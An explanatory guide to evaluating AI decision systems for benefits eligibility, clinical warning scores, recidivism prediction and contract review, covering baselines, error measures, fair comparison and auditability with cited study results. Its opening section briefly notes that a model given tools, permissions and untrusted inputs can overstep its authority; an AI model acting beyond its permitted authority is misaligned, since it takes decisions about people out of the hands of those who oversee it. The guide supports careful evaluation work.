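# How to Evaluate AI Decision Systems in High-Stakes Settings: Baselines, Scenarios and Auditability

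## What is being compared, and how does each kind of system decide?

Hospitals, insurers, banks and public agencies use AI systems to recommend or make decisions about people, such as whom a nurse sees first, whether an insurer should pay a claim it has refused, who gets a loan and who receives a benefit. Evaluating such a system means running it on a set of cases, comparing its decisions with those of an alternative, and judging whether it is good enough to use. The usual alternatives are a computer program that applies written rules, a trained model working alone, and the people who make the decisions now. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) reports that an AI company and a nonprofit are piloting tools that help caseworkers interpret the rules of SNAP, the largest US food-assistance programme.

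The object of evaluation is a **decision system**, which is everything that turns a case into a decision, including the model, rules, prompts, data sources, escalation steps and human reviewers. The definition is broad because a model that behaves acceptably in isolation can overstep its authority once it has tools, permissions and untrusted inputs, as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI assurance, notes.

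Governments differ on which decision systems their rules cover. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, covered any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including rule-based systems. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used a narrower definition in its April 2025 memo to federal agencies, which excludes systems that run only on human-defined rules from "AI". A US agency that replaces a rule-based program with a language model may therefore take on new duties, while the Canadian directive applied to both.

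### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes most obviously when a decision can cause serious harm, especially harm that can't be undone. The Canadian directive sorted systems into four levels, from impacts that are "reversible and brief" to impacts that are "irreversible and perpetual", and in July 2026 the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still took duration and reversibility into account. Under the OMB memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human oversees the system. Reversing a decision may not undo all its harm. Someone who wins an appeal over a refused food benefit may already have gone a month without it.

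Decision-makers must usually also give reasons for high-stakes decisions. For its more serious systems, the Canadian directive required departments to explain in plain language why a benefit was denied. California counties must send food-benefit applicants a notice stating the legal basis of the decision, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that this notice is often the only justification the public sees.

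Finally, errors come to light late or never. In an example from *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026), an insurer that routes a claim to ordinary handling may wait months or years for the information that would show whether the choice was sound. Appeals reveal some mistakes. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,483 US immigration appeal decisions from 2022 to 2025. In 20.1% of them, the appeals office either approved the petition or sent the case back, typically because of missing evidence or a procedural error. That figure excludes wrong refusals that nobody appealed, as well as wrong approvals.

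### One application, four deciders

An invented benefit shows how the deciders differ. A household qualifies if its monthly income is at most $2,000. A household above the limit still qualifies if its medical costs exceed 20% of its income, unless it has more than $10,000 in savings. Under the agency's written guidance, travel to treatment counts as a medical cost. If L means income within the limit, H means medical costs above 20% of income, and S means savings above $10,000, a household qualifies when L ∨ (H ∧ ¬S) is true, which means that L is true, or H is true and S is false.

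Ms Hale applies with an income of $2,150 and savings of $4,000. Her form lists $380 a month for medicines, and an attached letter lists another $120 a month for taxi fares to dialysis. Twenty per cent of her income is $430, so she qualifies only if the fares are counted, which brings her costs to $500.

In an evaluation, her application would be a **scenario**, which is one test case with the facts, the rules that apply, the decision requested and the acceptable answers. The **reference answer** is the answer or set of answers that the evaluation counts as correct, which here is to grant the application. If the fares were lowered to $40, her costs would fall to $420 and the reference answer would be to refuse it. Two versions of a scenario that differ in one such detail form a **contrast pair**.

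A *rule program* stores the conditions as code and checks the fields of the application against them. Governments call this practice Rules as Code. The OECD describes it as an official version of rules "in a machine-consumable form", in a definition reproduced by the Beeck Center (2025) at Georgetown University. Researchers coded the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most government work is still at the pilot stage and focuses on prescriptive rules, such as those for benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

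A **rule-based baseline** is a comparison system that applies explicit, written conditions or a fixed points score. Given the same fields, the program computes the same answer every time. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), who sell a rule engine of this kind, explain in *Confidently Wrong* that this guarantee covers only the execution of the code, not the earlier work of finding all the relevant source text and translating it into code. If the programmer tied "medical costs" to the single box on the form, Ms Hale's fares never enter the sum, and the program refuses her and everyone in her position every time. Language models can draft such code, but in the 2025 experiments behind Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, they did it better when the policy logic was simple, and the researchers insisted on human review.

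A *prompted language model* receives the rules as text, together with the form and the letter, and generates a decision with reasons. It can take the taxi fares into account even if nobody planned a field for them, but nothing in the way it generates text forces it to check every way an applicant could qualify. Simpson and colleagues tested for this weakness with an invented statute on spacecraft crews, in which pilots over a certain age need no proof of flight readiness, orbital missions cancel that exemption, and long flight experience overrides everything. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered all 68 scenarios correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 correctly. In all seven of its errors, Opus refused a qualified applicant. It also got every one of those seven scenarios wrong in each of ten runs, so a majority vote would not have helped.

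A prompt that told Opus to assess each exemption independently cut wrong refusals from seven to four, but it also produced 20 wrong approvals, and correct answers fell to 44 in total. In April, the model offered under the same name scored 67 out of 68 with the original prompt, although Anthropic had announced no new version. The rule engine's perfect score means little here because its coded rules also served as the answer key. In Ms Hale's case, a model would make the same kind of wrong refusal if it compared $2,150 with the $2,000 limit and checked nothing else. A model pushed too far towards approval would also approve her neighbour with the $40 fares.

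Evaluators often call a test of this sort "model-centric", a term with no settled definition. Here, a **model-centric baseline** is a comparison system in which a trained model, usually a prompted language model, makes the decision alone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) contrasts evaluating a model checkpoint, one saved version of a trained model, with evaluating the system around it. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) contrasts "model-oriented" evaluation with "outcome-oriented" evaluation, which looks at effects on users and society. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) distinguishes the model, the system and the interaction with a user, and argues that each claim should be tied to the level its evidence comes from. The definition used here is narrower than any of these.

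Even this baseline has a prompt and a way to access the rules, and these can matter as much as the choice of model. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on hard tax cases with its extended reasoning switched off. The model got 30% right when the prompt contained the whole statute, and 60% when it could search the statute as a file, with command-line tools and extra checks on its work. The same change lowered the score of Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model, from 34% to 11%.

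A **hybrid system** splits the work between a model and explicit rules or required review steps. In one design, a model reads the form and the letter and fills in the fields, then a rule program decides. Simpson and colleagues tested this design on 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal-reasoning tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 filling in the fields, the hybrid got 900 right (94.8%), against 871 (91.8%) for the same model deciding alone. Of the 29 extra correct answers, 21 came from two tasks with only 74 cases between them, one on hearsay and one on a protective clause in loan contracts. On the other seven tasks, the hybrid and the model alone scored about the same.

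The model can also write the rules themselves as a new program for each case, which a solver then runs. Dou and colleagues found that neither this method nor a direct answer was better in general. On 35 hard tax cases, writing programs raised GPT-5.1's score from 15.9% to 44.0% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 41.2% to 21.9%, with wide margins of error. Direct prompting produced more wrong answers, while programs more often failed to run, which at least alerts somebody to the problem. But many programs ran and gave wrong answers. In Ms Hale's case, a hybrid fails if the model enters $380 and omits the fares mentioned in the letter, because the program then applies the right rule to the wrong facts.

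The *human official* who handles the application today can read the letter, consult the guidance and phone Ms Hale to ask what the fares were for. A test of language models suggests that the phone call helps a good deal. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) scores models on 459 scenarios in which someone needs guidance on food benefits. Such guidance is easier to get partly right than an eligibility decision. In June 2026 the average pass rate was 28.2% for a single reply. Web search alone raised it to 32.7%, and letting models ask follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%. With both aids, the best model in October, Claude Opus 5, reached 76.93%.

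Officials also overlook letters, forget guidance, and differ in how strictly they interpret "medical cost". *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from the US policy institute CBPP, attributes errors in food-benefit payments largely to unintentional mistakes by caseworkers and households, or to eligibility systems that apply the policy incorrectly. The current process therefore already combines people and software, and has the faults of both.

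### Counting the errors

Suppose the agency runs 1,000 applications from households above the income limit through one of these systems. According to the reference answers, 100 of the applications qualify under the hardship exception. These 100 are the true cases, and the system flags a case by granting the benefit.

| | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System grants | 80 | 90 | 170 |
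| System refuses | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that are flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of non-cases left unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The 20 wrong refusals are false negatives, and the 90 wrong grants are false positives.

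Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. A program that refused every application would score higher, at 90%, but would deny the hardship exception to everyone who qualifies. Accuracy gives a wrong refusal the same weight as a wrong grant, and when true cases are rare, it mostly measures how a system treats applicants who don't qualify.

Positive predictive value can also mislead, because it depends on the share of applicants who qualify. If 300 of the 1,000 households qualified, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would make 240 correct grants and 70 wrong ones. Its positive predictive value would rise from 47% to 77% even though the system had not improved.

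Some systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. The **operating point** is the threshold at which the score triggers action, and it sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. A lower threshold might find 95 of the 100 qualifying households and wrongly grant 270 others, for a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 26%. To compare scores across all thresholds, evaluators use **AUROC**, the probability that a score ranks a random true case above a random non-case. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. AUROC does not measure how many households the agency will wrongly refuse at the threshold it picks, and it does not apply to a system that outputs only "grant" or "refuse", because such a system does not rank cases.

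### Five properties to test

All of these figures depend on the reference answers being correct. When Xiao and Cai (2026) corrected a faulty scoring program for 96 tax cases in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, although the answers themselves were unchanged. Where the reference answers record what human reviewers decided, *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) warns that a scorer can penalise decisions the written rules support. Later events don't settle whether a decision was good either because, as Helzner observes, a good decision can turn out badly and a poor one can turn out well by luck.

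A single target can also hide what an organisation gives up to reach it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites the US Social Security Administration, whose performance plan set a target of 215 days for initial disability claims and relied on automation to cut the backlog. The plan included very little detail on how the agency would measure the accuracy of the automated steps.

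Decision systems can be compared on consistency, response to context and oversight as well as correctness. Consistency is whether the same case gets the same decision each time. One measure is **pass^k**, the share of cases a system gets right on all of k repeated runs. Response to context is whether a decision changes when a relevant detail changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does, which contrast pairs are used to test. Oversight concerns the people whose job is to catch mistakes, and its characteristic failure is the **silent error**, a wrong decision that takes effect without anyone flagging it for review.

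**Auditability** is the degree to which an outsider can establish from the records what the decision was, who or what made it, and on what basis. It does not depend on whether the decision was correct. If Ms Hale appeals against a refusal, the tribunal has to find out whether the calculation included her taxi fares and, if not, at which step they were left out.

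## Which baselines should a new system have to beat?

Each baseline lacks something that the new system has, so beating it is evidence that this one thing helps. For example, beating a program that refuses everybody shows only that the system can tell some applicants apart. Beating the same language model without its rule program shows that the rule program helps. An evaluation therefore needs several baselines, chosen to fit what the evaluator wants to claim.

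| Baseline | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, given every time | The system can tell cases apart |
| The rules or points score now in force | Replacing the present tool would improve results |
| A simple statistical model with the same inputs | The new model's complexity helps |
| The same language model, prompted directly | The design around the model helps |
| The new system with one part removed | That part helps |
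| A stronger general model, prompted directly | The design is worth more than a model upgrade |
| The people who decide now, in their usual conditions | Switching would improve decisions |

Always giving the most common answer takes almost no computation and can be hard to beat on accuracy, as the example of 1,000 benefit applications showed. The simple statistical model is usually a *logistic regression*, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers call removing one part of the system an *ablation*. The list should include a stronger general model because models improve while developers are still building around an older one, and upgrading may cost less than maintaining a rule program.

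An agency deciding only whether to switch to a new system can skip the ablation. It has to compare the system with the people and software that make the decisions now, and with the cheapest alternative it could realistically buy. A developer who credits a particular design with good results has to run the ablation and prompt the same model directly, because the model might have done as well without the design.

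### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared simple formulas with expert judgment for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) begins with a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age and number of earlier offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

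Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical predictions with those of experts. In every one, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. A later meta-analysis, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000, pooled 136 studies. The formula was more accurate in 64 of them, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A gap smaller than about the difference between 50% and 60% correct counted as a tie. The experts usually had more information than the formula and never had less. Neither their experience nor their training made much difference.

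Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favour, because formulas generally cost less. By the same reasoning, an agency has little reason to buy an AI system that only matches a logistic regression. But these studies concerned predictions and diagnoses that somebody could later check, so they are weaker evidence about applying a written rule, such as deciding whether taxi fares count as a medical cost. Even in diagnosis, a formula and a doctor may differ mainly in operating point, meaning how readily they call a patient ill.

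Even a crude formula can do well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a formula for predicting how highly psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 of their graduate students. The formula combined each student's entrance-test score, college grades and the selectivity of their college. With weights fitted to the data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty's ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's, although that comparison covered only 23 of the students.

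Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula using the features they had coded did. In many hybrid systems, a language model likewise codes the facts and a program combines them.

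A formula can also imitate a particular expert. Fitted to the expert's past judgments, it applies the same policy without the expert's day-to-day variation. Such formulas usually beat the experts they imitate. In one apparent exception, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers averaged 74% correct and their formulas 72%. But when another researcher rescaled the skewed financial ratios before fitting the formulas, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than their officers. A simple baseline can therefore lose because its inputs were poorly prepared, so an evaluator should prepare it as carefully as the new system.

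### Two facts against 137

The best-known recent comparison involves COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear formula with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies the two inputs as the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, and reports that COMPAS had by then assessed more than a million offenders.

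Dressel and Farid also compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, the risk assessment specialists Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected to this comparison. They pointed out that the descriptions contained only facts relevant to reoffending, whereas judges must sort through a lot of irrelevant material. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Even with these advantages, the participants did worse than COMPAS by a small but statistically significant margin.

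Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants. Under conditions close to the original, the results were similar, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. Without feedback, people still scored 62%. People fell further behind when predicting arrests for violent crime, which occurred for only 11% of defendants. COMPAS and the logistic regression were each right 89% of the time, while people scored 83% with feedback and 60% without it. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the 11% figure.

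On that task COMPAS comfortably beat the participants, yet its accuracy was about the same as predicting "no" for everybody. An evaluator who compared COMPAS only with people would have missed this. Lin and colleagues also checked how well each method ranked defendants by risk. They used data from a second risk tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants ten more facts about each person. In the dataset with the fewest reoffenders, the half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of the reoffenders, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a logistic regression.

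*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 systematic review, found that logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as more complex methods such as random forests. For this task, logistic regression is therefore a harder baseline to beat than COMPAS or a group of online volunteers. How well judges would have done is unknown, because none of these experiments measured their decisions in court.

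### Why beating an old points score says little about a design

Hospitals spot patients who are getting worse by adding up points for abnormal vital signs. Two such scores, NEWS and MEWS, are common baselines for new AI systems. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, compared both with MedROAD V3, which combines three trained models. Every five minutes, MedROAD V3 estimates the risk that, within 12 hours, a patient in cardiac intensive care will need drugs to support their blood pressure, need a ventilator, or die. The test used past patient records from a Boston hospital.

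| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.578 |
| NEWS | 0.590 |
| Logistic regression | 0.758 |
| XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees | 0.805 |
| Full system, combining XGBoost with two neural networks | 0.816 |

The full system leads NEWS by about 0.23, but the logistic regression on the same 86 inputs accounts for about 0.17 of that. The split is approximate because Boulanger tested the points scores on a smaller set of records, on which the full system reached 0.826. Most of the lead therefore comes from richer inputs and from training on the right kind of patient. NEWS is meant for general wards, where most patients are stable. In cardiac intensive care nearly everyone is unwell, and NEWS does little better than chance. Boulanger draws the same conclusion and considers the logistic regression a more informative baseline than a severity score from the 1990s.

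Combining three models raises the score by only 0.011 over XGBoost alone. Removing any one of the three lowers the score by 0.002 to 0.008, while retraining the neural networks can shift their scores by as much as 0.008. The test set is also effectively smaller than its 435,307 five-minute windows suggest, because they come from 5,049 patients and windows from the same patient resemble one another. When Boulanger allowed for this, the margins of error grew almost fourfold. The extra models probably help, since removing one of the neural networks lowered the score in all four retrainings he ran, but by no more than 0.005.

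Boulanger also ran a less common baseline, which used only the inputs that ought to matter least. It received 29 facts about how staff had documented and managed each patient, but no physiological measurements, and scored 0.767. Staff tend to measure and record more when they are worried, so the predictions of a model given these facts may partly reflect the staff's own suspicions. However, removing the 29 inputs from the full system lowered its score by only 0.007, so it did not depend on them.

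The same pattern appears among emergency admissions in Taiwan. Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, measured AUROCs of 0.67 for NEWS, 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.82 for XGBoost at a hospital that supplied no training data. The gap can widen further when models also use information that NEWS does not, such as the triage notes and blood tests in *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024).

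NEWS is still a relevant baseline for a hospital that relies on it. At equal sensitivity, MedROAD V3 raised between 39% and 64% fewer alerts than the two points-based scores. This gives hospitals a reason to consider replacing those scores, though a logistic regression might bring much of the same benefit.

### A contract-review system against its baselines

A system built around a language model should beat the same model prompted directly. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) reports most of the relevant comparisons for a hybrid system that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating guidelines.

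PolicyGuard uses a language model to restate each guideline as an explicit condition, translate the condition into a logical formula, and write a true-or-false question for each fact in the formula. For example, one guideline is against overbroad definitions of confidential information. A contract breaks it if the definition covers written material that doesn't have to be marked "confidential", if the definition covers spoken information that nobody has to confirm in writing, or if the contract waives marking altogether. To review a contract, the model answers the questions from the relevant clauses and supplies supporting evidence. A symbolic program then evaluates the formula, so the model never decides whether the contract complies.

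The test paired 95 guidelines with five real contracts, for 475 decisions, and the company's legal team verified the reference answers. All the systems used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The researchers prompted it directly, and also tried asking it to reason step by step and to follow two standard forms of legal argument. They measured accuracy and *F1*, which combines positive predictive value (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS/(P + S). A true case here is a contract that breaks a guideline, and a system that finds none has an F1 of zero.

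| System | Accuracy | F1 | Right on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "compliant" | 86.5% | 0 | 86.5% |
| Direct prompt | 75.8% | 42.2 | 69.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 75.1% | 42.4 | 66.6% |
| Legal-reasoning prompt | 73.2% | 42.9 | 64.7% |
| Legal-syllogism prompt | 73.3% | 42.9 | 66.8% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 73.7 | 92.1% |

Always answering "compliant" beat every prompt on accuracy by more than ten points. The prompts found many of the violations but also raised many false alarms, and only 16% to 50% of their flags were correct, depending on the prompt and the contract. F1 is more useful here because it gives no credit for ignoring violations, but it also needs a baseline. Flagging every contract under every guideline would have scored about 23. PolicyGuard's advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. On one contract, for example, it found 79% of the violations,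 while the legal-reasoning prompt found 83%.

Malik and colleagues describe roughly 70% of the decisions as compliant, but a program that always answers "compliant" scores 86.5%, and its accuracy must equal the compliant share. At 86.5%, there are 411 compliant decisions and 64 violations, whereas a 70% share would mean about 142 violations. The higher share is almost certainly right, because the researchers count five violations in one of the contracts, which matches the program's score of 94.7% there. PolicyGuard scored slightly lower on that contract, at 94.4%. With only 64 violations, a few decisions can change F1 noticeably.

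PolicyGuard's lead widened when each decision was run ten times and counted as correct only if every run was right. The prompts' scores fell by 7 to 9 points, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, while PolicyGuard's fell by 1.3. The program that always answers "compliant" lost no points, so stability means little unless a system is also accurate.

In the ablation runs, the model scored 76.1% with the original guideline and 84.4% when it also received PolicyGuard's clearer restatement of the rule. The full system scored 93.4%. So nearly half of the 17-point gain came from writing the rules more clearly, which any organisation could do without a symbolic program. Even so, the best prompt scored below the 86.5% achieved by always answering "compliant".

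The other half came from splitting each decision into small questions and letting a program combine the answers. The ablation can't separate the effects of these two changes because it doesn't include a version in which the model answers the small questions and then draws its own conclusion. Difficulty with long contracts doesn't explain the difference, since giving the model only the most relevant paragraphs produced an F1 of 42.5 at best, no better than giving it the full text.

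Newer models narrowed the gap considerably. The researchers used 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts to compare PolicyGuard with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work through a folder of documents.

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork with Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 52.6 |
| Claude Cowork with Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 65.4 |
| PolicyGuard with the older Sonnet 4.5 | 87.1% | 70.8 |

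Malik and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the architecture, not the model. Their result shows that a good design can make up for an older model. Other runs also support their conclusion, including one in which PolicyGuard reached an F1 of 61.6 on the full test with Qwen-3-8B, a small open model. But moving Cowork from Sonnet to Opus raised its accuracy by 9.4 points, leaving a gap of 2.1 points, or about three decisions out of 160. Cowork also had to judge each contract against all 40 guidelines in a single request, which may have held it back. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, so anyone choosing a system today would need to repeat the comparison with current models.

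The test has no human baseline. The company's legal team supplied the reference answers, so it could not also be scored against them, and nobody knows how often a lawyer working at normal speed would have agreed with those answers. To find out, the company would need a second group of reviewers to check the same contracts under everyday conditions. Since the researchers intend PolicyGuard as a first pass for human reviewers, half of that group should work with its reports and half without.

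## What makes the comparison fair?

A comparison is fair when the systems differ only in the feature whose effect the evaluator wants to measure. Even a well-chosen baseline is of little use if it runs under worse conditions than the new system, so every system should get the same information, similar tuning, a matched operating point and the same permitted actions. The evaluator should also record versions, hide the systems' identities from whoever scores the answers, and choose cases that favour no system.

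### The same information at the same moment

Suppose the benefits agency tests a language model against its rule program on Ms Hale's application. If the model receives the letter about taxi fares and the program receives only the form, the model may do better only because it had the letter, even though an official could have typed the fares into the program. Similarly, an official who decided in the first week, before the dialysis clinic confirmed her appointments, had less information than a model that later receives the complete file.

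Timing mistakes are easy to make with hospital records. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, orders blood cultures and antibiotics. A model that sees those orders can predict sepsis, but the prediction doesn't help anyone because the doctor already suspects it. The computer scientist Donna Tjandra warns in Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* that data recorded after the doctor suspects sepsis can make a model look strong.

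Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, on 227,091 hospital visits. In one analysis, they ignored everything after the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems, so the model did not depend heavily on those orders.

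### Comparable tuning

If a developer refines the new system for months but writes the baseline's prompt in an afternoon, the comparison partly measures the difference in effort. The developer should try to improve both systems a similar number of times, using practice cases that are not in the test.

Wong and colleagues also compared version 2 of the Epic model with version 1. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. But every site had first tuned version 2 on its own past patients, an option that Epic introduced with that version. The improvement therefore reflects the combined effect of the new model and the local tuning, and a hospital that skips the tuning may see a smaller improvement.

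### Matched operating points

As the example of 1,000 benefit applications showed, moving the threshold changes a system's sensitivity and specificity. Two systems can therefore look unequal just because their developers chose different thresholds. As Boulanger points out, any system can reduce its alerts by detecting fewer cases.

To compare two systems fairly, an evaluator can set both to the same sensitivity and count false alarms, or set both to the same number of alerts and count the cases they find. *P-WIN deployment* (2026) made both comparisons for a warning system in a children's intensive care unit. The new system found more cases than the existing tool at an equal number of alerts, and raised fewer alerts at equal sensitivity. A hospital can also start from the workload its staff can handle, as *Using workload capacity indicators* did for four rule-based warning tools in 11 Australian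 hospitals.

A rule program or an official gives only a yes or no, so the evaluator has to adjust the other system to match. The evaluator also has to check thresholds at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the Epic model's threshold at 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

The unit of counting also has to match. Many warning systems rescore each patient every few minutes, and an evaluator can count every score separately or take only each patient's highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to evaluate version 2 of the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Comparing one product's per-patient figure with another's per-prediction figure could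 therefore show a large gap even if the two models were identical.

### The same permitted actions

A system that may refer a hard case to a person, or decline to answer, can avoid errors that a system without those options would make. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. The MARO system uses five language-model agents to answer questions from 245 Korean policy reports. Its main baseline searches the same reports and answers in a single model call, and it is told to decline if the retrieved text lacks the answer.

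Ten of the 100 test questions had no answer in the reports. The baseline declined all ten in every run, while MARO usually reported that the answer was missing and then offered related information. But the baseline also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions. When the researchers gave MARO a rule for declining, it declined five to eight of the ten unanswerable questions and six to 11 of the 90 answerable ones. Much of the original difference therefore came from the rules about declining, not from the use of five agents.

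A fair test gives the AI system and the baseline the same options. It also counts referrals separately from right and wrong answers, because a system that refers every case makes no mistakes but saves no work.

### Versions, scoring and choice of cases

The evaluator should record the exact version, settings, prompts and test date for each system, because a product's name is not enough to identify it. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using version 2 of its sepsis model and more than 100 were still using version 1, which performs much worse. Language models can even change under the same name, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did between March and April 2026. In *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, Gim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave the version number of the software they tested and kept the model unchanged throughout.

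Their trial also kept the reference answers separate from the predictions. Investigators first confirmed whether and when each patient had a cardiac arrest. The person who then ran the model did not know their findings.

Graders should not know which system produced an answer. Khoeurn and colleagues had a language model grade the same 100 answers twice, once with the record of MARO's final checking step and once without it. The correctness grades were the same for 95 answers, and the other five got higher grades when the record was included.

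Cases should come from ordinary practice, such as every admission over a set period, or from someone with no stake in the result. If developers must write the cases themselves, they should finish the system first. Khoeurn and colleagues, for example, last changed MARO's prompts and rules on 14 September 2026 and drafted the questions two weeks later.

### When unequal resources are fair

Some comparisons are between products an organisation could buy. For example, a hospital might be choosing between NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand, and a commercial model that reads dozens of items from the patient record. The hospital doesn't have to restrict the model to the inputs NEWS uses, because the extra inputs are part of what it would pay for. The result then applies only to the product as a whole, and the evaluator should report the product's cost alongside its accuracy.

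Buyers should still look for cheaper alternatives. MARO's answers were more complete than the baseline's, by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2. But they were not reliably more correct, and MARO made at least 3.4 times as many model calls. Two simplified versions of MARO, without the planning, selection and checking steps, gave about equally complete answers with less than a third as much prompt text. A ministry that compared only MARO and the baseline might pay for steps it doesn't need.

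Even here, evaluators have to test the products on the same cases and score them the same way. They should run each product as the buyer would, including any review by staff.

### Six early warning scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) met most of these conditions. It compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays by adults on general wards at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States, from March 2019 to November 2023. Three were public points scores (MEWS, NEWS and its revision, NEWS2) and three were proprietary AI scores (eCARTv5, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index). The task was to predict whether a patient would die on the ward or go straight to intensive care within 24 hours. One of these events occurred in 4.6% of stays.

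Epic's index updated most often, so the researchers paired each of its readings with the latest value of every other score. They then drew one reading at random from each stay, which kept long stays from dominating the results, and repeated the draw 100 times. Yale New Haven Health, which runs the hospitals, says nobody modified any of the scores for the test.

The researchers compared the scores at the two levels NEWS uses for moderate and high risk. At the moderate level, a NEWS of 5, they chose a cutoff for each of the other scores that brought its sensitivity as close as possible to that of NEWS, about 52%. At the high level, a NEWS of 7, they matched the specificity of NEWS, about 98.5%. In the table, PPV is positive predictive value, and the last three columns refer to the high level.

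| Score | AUROC | PPV, moderate | PPV, high | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients flagged | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 46,682 | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 50,512 | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 51,491 | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 29,036 | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 37,996 | 53.7% | 1 hour |
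| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60,547 | 64.9% | 5 hours |

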